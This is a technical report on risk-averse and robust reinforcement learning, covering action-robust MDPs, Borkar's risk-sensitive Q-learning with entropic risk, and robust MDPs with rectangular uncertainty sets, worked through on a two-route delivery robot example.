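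The researchers do not insist on this version, since a belief in a hostile or unpredictable environment would produce similar behavior in their simulations. Most people like options that keep further choices open, even when the choices bring no extra reward. The researchers predict that anxious people should like these options less, because each further choice is another chance to choose badly. The balloon and predator tasks do not test this prediction.

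### An attacker who sometimes takes control

Klima and colleagues arrived at the same target from a concern with critical systems, such as power grids and transport networks, where a component may fail or come under attack. In their reading, the learner chooses the next action with probability 1 − κ, and an attacker chooses the action with the lowest Q-value with probability κ. Their method, Q(κ), is Gaskett's rule with κ in place of β, and they describe it as comparable to his. Under this reading, the parameter is the probability of losing control to an attacker, which an engineer might be able to estimate.

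Klima and colleagues also generalize the method to any number of possible controllers, each with its own rule for acting and its own probability, which may depend on the state. A random failure, for example, becomes a controller that picks actions uniformly at random. A second method, Expected SARSA(κ), replaces the value of the best next action with the average value of the actions the learner actually takes, including exploratory ones. In a version for two cooperating agents, the attacker can seize each agent with probability κ/2, but never both at once.

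Convergence follows from Littman and Szepesvári's theory of generalized MDPs, because a fixed mixture of maximum and minimum is a non-expansion. For any fixed κ, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) both converge to the optimal values under that level of attack if γ is below 1 and the usual conditions on rewards, learning rates and exploration hold. The proof for Expected SARSA(κ) also requires a fixed exploration rate. If κ shrinks to zero during learning, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary optimal Q-values, and so does Expected SARSA(κ) if its exploration also decays to zero in the right way.

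The experiments used γ = 1, which the proof for fixed κ doesn't cover. The first task was Cliff Walking, a standard grid in which each move carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and returns the learner to the start. In the second, Puddle World, one agent steers a robot vertically and another steers it horizontally, and they must keep it out of puddles that carry a penalty of 100.

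In one set of tests, Klima and colleagues measured returns during training, with κ = 0.1 and one action in ten chosen at random for exploration. They tested the methods in an environment where every action worked as intended, one where random actions replaced 10% of the choices, and one where the attacker replaced 10%. The κ methods did best over the first 100 runs, particularly under attack. Over 100,000 runs they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as plain Expected SARSA. Some advantage is to be expected even without attacks, because a learner that explores at random next to a cliff will sometimes step off it, and Q-learning's values don't account for this risk.

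In the more relevant test, Klima and colleagues trained each method without attacks and then exposed it to them at rates from 0.1% to 20% per state, with κ set to the true rate. In Puddle World, Q(κ) did best over the whole range. Even at κ = 0.001, it found a path as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. In Cliff Walking, the κ methods were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, which Klima and colleagues attribute to that grid having few short, safe paths.

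Engineers rarely know the exact rate of attack. When Klima and colleagues kept κ at 0.1 and varied the true rate around it, their methods still beat the alternatives in Puddle World and roughly matched SARSA in Cliff Walking. This suggests that κ only needs to be approximately right, at least in small grids and for errors of this size.

### Action-robust MDPs

In the same year, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the idea a formal criterion. In their probabilistic action-robust MDP, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability at each step, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return against the most harmful adversary. If we write β for this probability, the value of a state is

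V(s) = (1 − β) · max Q(s, a) + β · min Q(s, a)

In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) write out this equation for runs of fixed length and prove that it gives the optimal policy. Apart from the fixed length, their equation has the same solution as Gaskett's. His rule therefore finds the best policy for someone whose actions go wrong with probability β, in the most harmful way available.

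An optimal policy for this problem never needs to randomize, because only one side's action counts at each step and the adversary gains nothing from guessing what the agent will do. Tessler and colleagues contrast this with a noisy version for continuous actions, such as forces, in which the system carries out a blend of both sides' actions. In the noisy version, each side's best action can depend on the other's, and the best policy may be random. The adversary's effect resembles a sudden push in the first version and a constant disturbance in the second, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

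Tessler and colleagues also prove that the probabilistic version is a special case of a robust MDP. If action b replaces action a with probability β, the chance of reaching s′ becomes (1 − β) · P(s′ | s, a) + β · P(s′ | s, b), so choosing the worst b amounts to choosing the worst model from a set of such mixtures. Conveniently, the designer specifies this uncertainty set with one number, β.

For continuous control, Tessler and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other on simulated robots, one for the agent and one for the adversary. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they tried replacement probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2 and tested the policies on body masses absent from training. Values of 0.1 to 0.15 worked best. In most of the other simulations, both versions beat the standard method, even when nothing disturbed the robot. The probabilistic version failed on a pole-balancing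 task. One explanation they offer is that a strong adversary stops the agent from ever learning to balance. Gaskett's learner that never reached its goal may be an early case of the same problem.

The two groups' results differ on whether the agent must face the adversary during training. In Klima's grids, training without attacks was enough, but with Tessler's networks, the probabilistic version improved only when the adversary also acted during training. One possible reason is that the adversary's interventions supply useful exploration, since the probabilistic version beat the standard method on Hopper even without other exploration noise.

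Liu and colleagues asked how much data such a policy needs. Their algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of each Q-value, and uses the high ones to choose the agent's actions and the low ones to choose the adversary's. It reports the gap between them as a bound on how far the current policy is from the best. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the number of runs needed to come within a small error ε of the best value grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible rate for an ordinary MDP has the same form, so protecting against replaced actions requires almost no extra data. In tests on Cliff Walking and a pendulum, the algorithm generally earned much more reward than a non-robust one when actions were disturbed, and it converged faster than Klima's method. The disturbances were random actions or a fixed push, which are milder than the adversary in the theory.

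*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on Tessler's two versions and notes that most research on robust policies still concerns attacks on what the agent observes. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) considers an adversary that removes actions from agents that learn by playing against themselves.

β-pessimism's main limitation is that its adversary can only use the agent's own actions. If the fast route in the original example has a true crash rate of 5% but the model uses 1%, no value of β corrects the error, because none of the robot's actions corresponds to a more dangerous road. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a competing method, tested the probabilistic version in some experiments and found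 it "lacking in robustness".

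## Borkar's risk-sensitive control and its link to the worst case

The risk-sensitive criterion accounts for every outcome and its probability but gives bad outcomes extra weight. Adjusting its single parameter, θ, moves the criterion from the average return to the worst outcome. It is older than Heger's criterion, which does not account for how likely bad luck is, and Gaskett's rule, which protects mainly against bad choices. The control theorist Vivek Borkar published a form of Q-learning for the risk-sensitive criterion in 2002.

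### The entropic risk of a return

Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, trace the criterion to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972. The entropic risk of a return R is

U(R, θ) = −(1/θ) · ln E[ exp(−θR) ]

where θ is positive and E is the average over runs. The function exp(−θR) rises steeply as R falls, so a few very bad runs can dominate the average. The logarithm and the division by −θ convert the result back into units of reward. A return that is always 6 has an entropic risk of 6 at every θ, so we can read U as a certainty equivalent, the sure return that is worth as much as the gamble. Despite the name, higher values are better.

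García and Fernández's survey is inconsistent about which sign of the parameter means caution. In this report, a positive θ always means caution. Under the expectation criterion, minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, but Biswas and Borkar warn that this fails for exponentials. Someone who maximizes the average of exp(θR) seeks risk, while someone who minimizes the average of exp(−θR) avoids it.

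For small θ, we can replace exp(−θR) with 1 − θR + θ²R²/2, whose average is 1 − θE[R] + θ²E[R²]/2. Since ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, the logarithm of this average is about −θE[R] + (θ²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²). The last bracket is the variance of R, so dividing by −θ gives

U(R, θ) ≈ E[R] − (θ/2) · Var(R)

As θ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and only the average is left. The fast route in the two-route example has an average of 8.9 and a variance of about 120.

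| θ | Fast route, entropic risk | Fast route, approximation | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 0.05 | −14.7 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.1 | −54.0 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 1 | −95.4 | −51.0 | 6 |

The slow route has the higher entropic risk once θ exceeds about 0.0205. Under the approximation, the switch happens at 0.048. This is because variance doesn't distinguish unusually good returns from unusually bad ones, and nearly all of the fast route's variance comes from the crash. For large θ, the approximation can be too pessimistic. At θ = 2, it gives the fast route a value of −111, lower than any return the route can produce.

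Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to U. Reward that the decision maker has already collected therefore has no effect on later choices, and the state doesn't need to include a running total. But entropic risk cannot describe somebody who could absorb one loss of 50 but not two, since it treats the second loss exactly like the first.

### The limit at the worst outcome

Let m be the lowest possible return and p its probability. The quantity exp(−θR) is never above exp(−θm), and it equals exp(−θm) with probability p. Its average therefore lies between p · exp(−θm) and exp(−θm), which gives

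m ≤ U(R, θ) ≤ m + ln(1/p)/θ

As θ grows, the last term vanishes and U approaches m.

In *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Coraluppi and Marcus (1998) state this limit for whole decision processes. Over a fixed number of steps, the entropic criterion tends to the worst total among runs with positive probability, which is Heger's criterion. They extend the link to discounted processes that never end. Their companion report, *Risk-Sensitive and Minimax Control of Discrete-Time, Finite-State Markov Decision Processes* (1998), illustrates the link with a machine replacement problem.

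Probability still matters at any finite θ, though only through its logarithm, so entropic risk can break the ties that Heger's criterion cannot. If the slow route also has a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, its value at θ = 0.1 is 5.6, compared with −54 for the fast route, and it stays ahead at every higher θ. If a crash on the slow route loses 101 instead of 100, Heger's criterion selects the fast route, but entropic risk does so only when θ exceeds about 9.

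Intermediate values of θ do not always give an efficient compromise between the average and the worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus show this with a one-step choice, which I translate into rewards:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 or −2, equally likely | −1 | −2 |
| Near-certain | −1.01 (98%), −0.01 (1%), −2.01 (1%) | −1.01 | −2.01 |
| Certain | −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.02 |

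At θ = 0.1 the entropic criterion selects the near-certain action, although the coin toss has a better average and a better worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus therefore propose a mixed objective that maximizes the average subject to a limit on the worst case. But the example counts against entropic risk only if nothing matters except the average and the worst case. The near-certain action cuts the chance of losing about 2 from 50% to 1% and lowers the average by only 0.01, a trade many people would accept.

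### An adversary who pays for changing the model

So far the probabilities have been exact. Entropic risk also gives some protection when they are wrong, because it equals the worst average return over alternative models, with a penalty for moving away from the nominal one. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), used this identity to connect risk-sensitive and robust MDPs:

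U(R, θ) = min over M of { E_M[R] + (1/θ) · KL(M ‖ P) }

P is the nominal model, and M is any model that gives positive probability only to outcomes possible under P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(M/P) under M. It is zero when M equals P and grows as M puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under P. Osogami prints the risk parameter as the weight on the penalty, but the paper's definition of entropic risk requires the reciprocal. With the printed weight, more caution would give the adversary less freedom.

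To see why the identity holds, consider the tilted model M*, which multiplies the nominal probability of each return x by exp(−θx) and rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting M* into the definition of the divergence shows that, for every M,

E_M[R] + KL(M ‖ P)/θ = U(R, θ) + KL(M ‖ M*)/θ

The last term is never negative and is zero only when M = M*. The tilted model is therefore the adversary's best choice, and the minimum is U.

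On the fast route at θ = 0.0205, the adversary raises the crash probability from 1% to about 8.8%. At that probability, the average return is 0.32 and the penalty is 5.68. Their sum is 6, the same as the value of the slow route. The adversary raises the crash probability to 2.9% at θ = 0.01 and to 71% at θ = 0.05.

Osogami extends the identity to processes with a fixed number of steps. The adversary chooses new transition probabilities in each state and is penalized by the divergence at every step. The best policy against this adversary is also the best policy for entropic risk, and ordinary backward dynamic programming can find it. A standard robust MDP instead limits the adversary to models in an uncertainty set, with no penalty for choosing any of them.

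The identity also guarantees that, if the true model is M, the average return is at least U(R, θ) − KL(M ‖ P)/θ. Suppose the fast route's true crash rate is 5% but the nominal model uses 1%, an error that no value of Gaskett's β can correct. At θ = 0.0205, the guaranteed minimum for the fast route is 6 − 2 = 4, and its true average is 4.5.

This guarantee does not cover outcomes that the nominal model leaves out, because the penalty for adding them is infinite. If a designer sees 100 safe trips and sets the crash rate to zero, the fast route has an entropic risk of 10 at every θ. Heger's criterion fails in the same way when the estimated support omits a possible outcome.

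### Long-run reward and its eigenvalue

Borkar's rule is for processes that run forever without discounting. Total reward usually grows without limit in such a process, so the criterion is the entropic risk of the total over n steps, divided by n, as n becomes large. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Where the ordinary Bellman equation adds a reward, the equation for this criterion therefore multiplies by exp(−θr):

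λ · V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−θ · r(s, a, s′)) · V(s′)

The unknowns are a positive number V(s) for each state and one positive number λ for the whole process. V measures exponentiated losses, so the decision maker takes a minimum.

For a fixed policy, the numbers P(s′ | s) · exp(−θr) form a matrix with one row for each state s and one column for each next state s′. Each row of the matrix's nth power adds up to the average of exp(−θ × total reward) over n steps from that state. When n is large, each further step multiplies these sums by approximately λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The entropic risk per step is therefore −(1/θ) · ln λ. V is the matching eigenvector and shows how much worse it is to start in one state than in another.

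Suppose a working robot earns 10 per step and has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. In repair it loses 20 per step, and each repair step has a 20% chance of being the last. A breakdown therefore loses 100 on average, the same as a crash in the earlier example, and the robot earns about 8.6 per step in the long run. At θ = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.9986, so the entropic risk per step is only about 0.14. The same θ lowered the value of a single fast trip only from 8.9 to 8.0. The drop is much larger here because the exponential gives very high weight to rare repairs that last a very long time. This weighting also shows in the eigenvector V, which is 11.4 times as high in repair as in the working state. That ratio is equivalent to a loss of 243, compared with 143 under the ordinary average.

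Biswas and Borkar give the main result for finite processes. If every state can be reached from every other under every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state), the equation has a solution that is unique up to the scale of V. Taking the minimizing action in each state then gives an optimal policy. The criterion is appealing partly because it can be solved this way. A weighted sum of mean and variance also reflects risk, but it has no such step-by-step equation.

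### Borkar's learning rule

The multiplicative equation needs the transition probabilities. Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, proposed a learning rule that does without them. It changes one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · exp(−θr) · min Q(s′, a′) / Q(s₀, a₀)

The minimum is over the next actions a′, and (s₀, a₀) is a reference pair the designer picks in advance. As with V, lower entries are better.

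Dividing by the reference entry solves two problems. The eigenvalue equation holds for any multiple of V, so nothing in it fixes the scale of the table, and the learner doesn't know λ. Once the table settles, each entry satisfies

Q(s₀, a₀) · Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−θr) · min Q(s′, a′)

This is the eigenvalue equation with the reference entry in place of λ. The reference entry therefore converges to λ, and the learner can calculate the entropic risk per step from it. Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025) give the fixed-policy version of the rule in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*. They motivate it with the power method, a standard way to find a dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling.

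In the repeated deliveries without discounting, with θ = 0.05 and the slow route as the reference, the slow entry settles at exp(−0.3), about 0.74, which is an entropic risk of 6. The fast entry settles at 2.08. Once the other values have settled, a safe fast trip gives a sample of 0.61 and a crash gives one of 148. A plain average of these samples stays at 0.61 until the first crash, so the fast route looks better than the slow one. If that crash comes within the first 1,100 trips, the average jumps above 0.74 and the fast route looks worse. For ordinary returns, only a crash within the first 27 trips had this effect.

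Borkar proved that the table converges with probability 1, using the differential-equation method. Write F(Q) for the right-hand side of the equation above. On average, each update moves an entry by the learning rate times F(Q)/Q(s₀, a₀) − Q. If we think of the learning rates as short intervals of time, the table follows a noisy version of the path given by

dQ/dt = F(Q)/Q(s₀, a₀) − Q

The conditions that ordinary Q-learning places on the learning rates let the path run for as long as necessary and make the noise fade. If the table also stays bounded and every path leads to the same point, the learner converges to that point.

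Most of the work in Borkar's proof is analyzing the differential equations. The main idea is visible with a fixed policy, where F multiplies the table by a matrix. Dividing by the reference entry changes only how fast the table moves, and subtracting Q changes only its length, so its direction approaches that of the matrix's dominant eigenvector, as in the power method. Once the table is c times this eigenvector, with the eigenvector scaled to equal 1 at the reference pair, the equation reduces to dc/dt = λ − c, and c approaches λ. Choosing the best action makes F nonlinear, so this argument is not enough for the general proof.

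### An actor-critic version for larger problems

A table with one entry for every state and action is impractical in large problems. Guin and colleagues therefore use an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates values and the actor adjusts the policy. The critic approximates V with a weighted sum of state features.

To find which policy changes reduce λ, the actor needs averages over a different process from the one it observes. In that process, the probability of each transition is multiplied by exp(−θr) · V(s′)/(λ · V(s)). This process is the long-run form of the tilted model that Osogami's adversary chooses. The algorithm estimates the averages by reweighting the transitions it observes.

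Guin and colleagues tested the method on grids with 9, 100 and 10,000 states, where each move goes in the intended direction half the time. In most states, cautious actions give rewards of −6 or −8 and risky ones give −1 or −9, so the risky actions are better on average (−5 against −7) but have four times the standard deviation. If we ignore where the moves lead, the cautious actions are better under entropic risk once θ exceeds about 0.35. At θ = 1, the algorithm found policies with a lower standard deviation than methods that optimize average or discounted reward. At θ = 0.001, its results were similar to those of the other methods, as expected from the theory.

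On the largest grid, an earlier risk-sensitive method by Moharrami and colleagues failed to reduce the exponential cost at either θ. It was also slower, as these run times for 100 million steps show:

| Method | 9 states | 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Guin and colleagues | 11,000 s | 33,200 s |
| Moharrami and colleagues | 20,700 s | 49,600 s |
| Average reward | 7,500 s | 17,900 s |

Guin and colleagues call their policies more robust because the average cost plus one standard deviation was lower. No single step in these grids can cost more than 10, so the tests show that the method reduces ordinary variation, but not how well it limits rare, extreme costs.

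### Why discounting complicates the policy

Discounting makes entropic risk harder to optimize. Write the return as R = r + γR′, where r is a known immediate reward and R′ is the return from the next step onward. Substituting this into the definition gives

U(R, θ) = r + γ · U(R′, γθ)

The risk parameter shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state.

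Suppose the robot makes deliveries forever with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.05. The parameter that applies t deliveries from now is 0.05 × 0.9ᵗ, which is above the threshold of 0.0205 for the first nine deliveries and below it after that. The best plan is to take the slow route nine times and the fast route forever after, which is worth about 67, compared with 60 for always taking the slow route. At the start, a crash on the tenth delivery is less alarming because discounting reduces the loss to 39. But an owner who reconsiders at the tenth delivery, still with θ = 0.05, will again want nine slow trips first, and one who keeps reconsidering this way will never take the fast route.

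Coraluppi and Marcus say that discounted minimax control also lacks a stationary optimal policy in general. This can't be right when the decision maker observes the state, because the policy that takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state is stationary and optimal for Heger's criterion.

Under entropic risk, every finite MDP has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after finitely many steps. The risk parameter at step t is γᵗθ, which shrinks toward zero, and Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that some stationary policy is optimal for all sufficiently small θ. The result was already in the literature, but they found that one inequality in the original proof was false and supply a new proof. The result can fail with infinitely many states.

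Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use this structure to compute near-optimal policies. Their policies change over the first N periods only, and N grows with the logarithm of the required precision. At γ = 0.9, ten times the precision takes about 22 more periods. (Their labels "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" are the wrong way round for the cost formula they use.)

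Another approach is to change the criterion. In 1975 Evan Porteus studied a recursion that keeps θ fixed:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) · ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−θ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here Q is in units of reward again, so higher is better. The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and a stationary policy is optimal for it. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, turned the recursion into two learning rules. The recursion contains the logarithm of an average, which can't be estimated by averaging the logarithms of samples. One rule avoids the logarithm by learning exponentiated values. The other keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the average and takes the logarithm of that estimate.

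Their example shows how much the recursion can change a close decision. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that loses 10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the risky action has a slightly higher expected value, 0.92 against 0.83. At θ = 0.1, the recursion gives the safe action a value of 0 and the risky one a value of −47.6.

Thoppe and colleagues equate the recursion's solution with the true exponential criterion for the discounted return. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, treats that solution as a surrogate that can rank stationary policies differently from the true criterion. In the repeated deliveries at θ = 0.05, the recursion selects the slow route forever, which loses about 7 under the true criterion.

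The follow-up also bounds the gap between the two optimal values for processes with nonnegative rewards in which every policy eventually reaches an end state. Measured before taking logarithms, the gap is at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected number of steps to the end. If γ = 0.99 and runs can average 50 steps, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be of much use because values on this scale lie between 0 and 1.

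Naskar and colleagues prove that the errors of both rules shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates. They also tested the rules on a slippery cliff grid. At θ = 0.0001 the rule for exponentiated values took the short route beside the cliff, as ordinary Q-learning did, and at θ = 10 both rules kept further away. A fall costs 30, so at θ = 10 its weight is at least e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰. The test therefore compares a criterion close to the average with one close to the worst case, and gives little information about values of θ in between.

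If every run eventually ends, we can avoid the problem by not discounting at all. The risk parameter then stays constant. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a Q-learning rule for this case:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 − exp(−θz)), where z = r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The quantity z measures how much better the step went than expected. When θz is small, the bracket is about θz, so the update is close to ordinary Q-learning with a rescaled learning rate. At θ = 0.0205, a step with z = −110 changes the entry almost four times as much as the ordinary rule would.

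Without discounting, however, entropic risk can be minus infinity even when the average is finite. In the repair example, each further step of repair has a probability of 0.8 and multiplies the exponential by exp(20θ). Once θ reaches about 0.0112, 0.8 exp(20θ) is at least 1 and the average of the exponential diverges, although the expected cost of a repair is still 100. Su and colleagues prove convergence when θ is small enough to keep the values finite. Their algorithm returns minus infinity if z leaves a preset range, a sign that θ may be too high.

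### How much data the criterion needs

Even when the values are finite, they can be very hard to learn. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, analyze this for a learner that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. Their criterion applies entropic risk at every step with a fixed θ, which gives the same equation as Porteus's recursion, so the results do not directly cover the entropic risk of the whole return. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to come within a small error ε grows, in the hardest cases, at least as fast as

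SA/(ε²θ²) · exp(θ/(1 − γ))

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This lower bound, first released in 2025, applies to learning the values and to learning a good policy. Mortensen and Talebi also give an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated model. Their upper bound for it has 2θ in place of θ in the exponential, so a large gap remains.

The corresponding rate under the expectation criterion is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³). At γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is 8,000, whereas exp(θ/(1 − γ)) is about 485 million at θ = 1 and 72 billion at θ = 1.25.

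The hard cases are simple MDPs in which each action leads either to a good state that earns 1 at every step or to a bad state that earns nothing. The two returns differ by 1/(1 − γ), so the exponential gives the bad one a relative weight of exp(θ/(1 − γ)). A bad outcome can therefore affect the value noticeably even if its probability is only about exp(−θ/(1 − γ)), and the learner needs on the order of exp(θ/(1 − γ)) samples to see it at all.

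Many problems are much easier than the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on RiverSwim, a row of eight states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, using γ = 0.95 and between 160 and 1,600 samples. Reaching a given accuracy took more samples at θ = 1 than under the plain average, and many more at θ = 1.25. But the whole test used far fewer samples than the lower bound requires in the worst case.

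In the two-route example, greater caution means that more data is needed to justify taking the fast route. At θ = 0.0205, the slow route is better if the fast route's crash rate exceeds 1%, and about 300 trips on the fast route without a crash can rule that out with 95% confidence. At θ = 0.1, the threshold falls to about one crash in 120,000 trips, and the same confidence takes about 365,000 trips without a crash.

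## Robust Markov decision processes: the worst case over models

Entropic risk guards against model errors by charging an adversary for moving away from the nominal model. A robust MDP sets a limit instead. The modeler specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 that contains every model that could plausibly be true, and the adversary chooses the worst of them. The best policy π is the one that attains

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ return under π and P ]

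The adversary minimizes an ordinary average, so the criterion is cautious about which model is true but neutral about chance within each model.

Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973. It became an active field after 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the theory for the kind of uncertainty set still used most. Grand-Clément's notes give current versions of the main theorems, and the statements below follow those notes unless another source is named.

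In the two-route example, suppose we know only that the crash probability on the fast route is at most u. The adversary sets the probability to u, so the route's robust value is 10 − 110u. The robot therefore takes the slow route when u exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6%, the same break-even rate as before. If u is 3%, the fast route guarantees an average of 6.7, but if u is 5%, it guarantees only 4.5. Our best estimate of the crash rate affects this choice only if it changes u.

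### Why the general problem is hard

We could find the worst model at a glance here, but in general finding it is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that this is true even when the policy is fixed and the set of models is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the set is also in the set.

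Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. To turn this into a robust MDP, we make each town a state and give the traveler no choices. Each visit to the home town, including the start, gives a reward of 1. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to one, as usual, and we also require the probabilities on the roads into each town to sum to one.

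The adversary tries to keep the traveler away from home. Under the added rule, the traveler spends equal time in every town they keep returning to, so with n towns the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Variation in that time raises the expected return, because discounting makes an early visit gain more than an equally late one loses. The expected return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if every journey home takes exactly n steps, which requires the round trip to exist. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the lowest return is about 2.91 if there is a round trip and higher if there isn't. A fast way to compute the lowest return would thus also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

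The added rule makes the problem difficult because it links the states. If the adversary sends more traffic from one town to another, less can arrive at the second from everywhere else. Without the rule, the adversary could deal with each town separately.

### Rectangularity

In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. A set is state-action rectangular if it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action, and the adversary may combine any choices from these sets. A set is state-rectangular if it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s) for each state, which may link the transition probabilities of different actions in that state. Every state-action rectangular set is also state-rectangular.

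We can test whether a set of models is state-rectangular by combining any two of its models into a third, which uses the first model's probabilities in some states and the second's in the others. The set is state-rectangular if the third model always belongs to it.

Suppose a robot crosses two bridges, and both have the same crash rate, between 1% and 5% depending on the weather. A model with 1% on one bridge and 5% on the other combines rates from two models in the set of possible models but is not in the set itself, so the set is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding all such combinations. This doesn't change the worst model, which has 5% on both bridges, but it would if bad weather on one bridge meant good weather on the other.

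Grand-Clément proves that this assumption is about as weak as it can be. Among closed convex sets, the state-rectangular ones are exactly those for which the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions. They are also exactly those for which there is always a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. Particular problems can still be easy without rectangularity, for instance if the rewards have a special form.

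### The robust Bellman equation

With a state-action rectangular set, the equation is

Q(s, a) = min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The adversary chooses the probabilities p, and the decision maker then gets the usual average under p. The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason as in the ordinary and worst-outcome equations, so the equation has exactly one solution.

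We still have to show that this solution is the best return that a policy can guarantee. Let V(s) be the highest Q-value in state s, and let π* be the policy that takes the action with that value. Let P* be the model that attains the minimum in the equation for every state and action at once. P* is in the set because the set is rectangular.

Under every model in the set, taking one step with π* and then receiving V(s′) is worth at least V(s) on average. Repeating this argument at each step shows that the expected return of π* from s is at least V(s) under every model. No policy can guarantee more, because substituting P* into the robust equation gives the ordinary Bellman equation for P*, so V is the highest expected return under P*, even among policies that randomize or remember the whole history.

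A robust MDP of this kind has an optimal policy as simple as an ordinary MDP's, with one fixed action in each state, whatever the starting state. That policy is also optimal for an ordinary MDP with a single pessimistic model, P*. But we usually can't write P* down in advance, because the worst probabilities depend on which next states are bad, and that depends on the values we are trying to find.

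### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration adds one step to ordinary value iteration. Each round first minimizes the value of every state and action over the uncertainty set of models, then maximizes over actions in each state as usual. The minimization is simple for common uncertainty sets.

In an L∞ set, each transition probability can differ from its nominal value by at most δ, while an L1 set limits the sum of the absolute differences to ε. Suppose an action has four possible next states. The second column below gives the reward plus the discounted value for each state.

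| Next state | Value | Nominal | Worst case, L∞ with δ = 0.02 | Worst case, L1 with ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Late | 8 | 35% | 33% | 35% |
| Breakdown | −20 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Crash | −100 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Average | | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

For both sets, the adversary moves probability from the best next states to the worst. Under the L1 limit of 0.08, it can move 0.04, because each move counts once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. It moves all of this from "on time" to "crash". Under the L∞ limit, each probability can change by only 0.02, so the adversary moves 0.02 from "on time" to "crash" and another 0.02 from "late" to "breakdown". The total change is the same, but the worst case is less severe under the L∞ limit because the adversary can't move all 0.04 from the best state to the worst.

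*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the L∞ procedure that Behzadian and colleagues devised in 2021. The procedure sorts the next states by value and works inward from both ends of the list, moving as much probability as the limits allow. With n next states, this takes on the order of n log n operations, while a general linear-programming solver would take on the order of n³·⁵ times the number of digits in the input. The same approach works for interval sets, which give each probability its own lower and upper limit.

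The outer step takes the highest of the inner step's Q-values in each state, which is no harder than in an ordinary MDP.

We can stop when a round changes no value by more than some small amount c. The next round can change the values by at most γc, the one after by at most γ²c, and so on. The values are therefore within c/(1 − γ) of the solution. If we call this distance ε, the policy that looks best according to the current values guarantees a return within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

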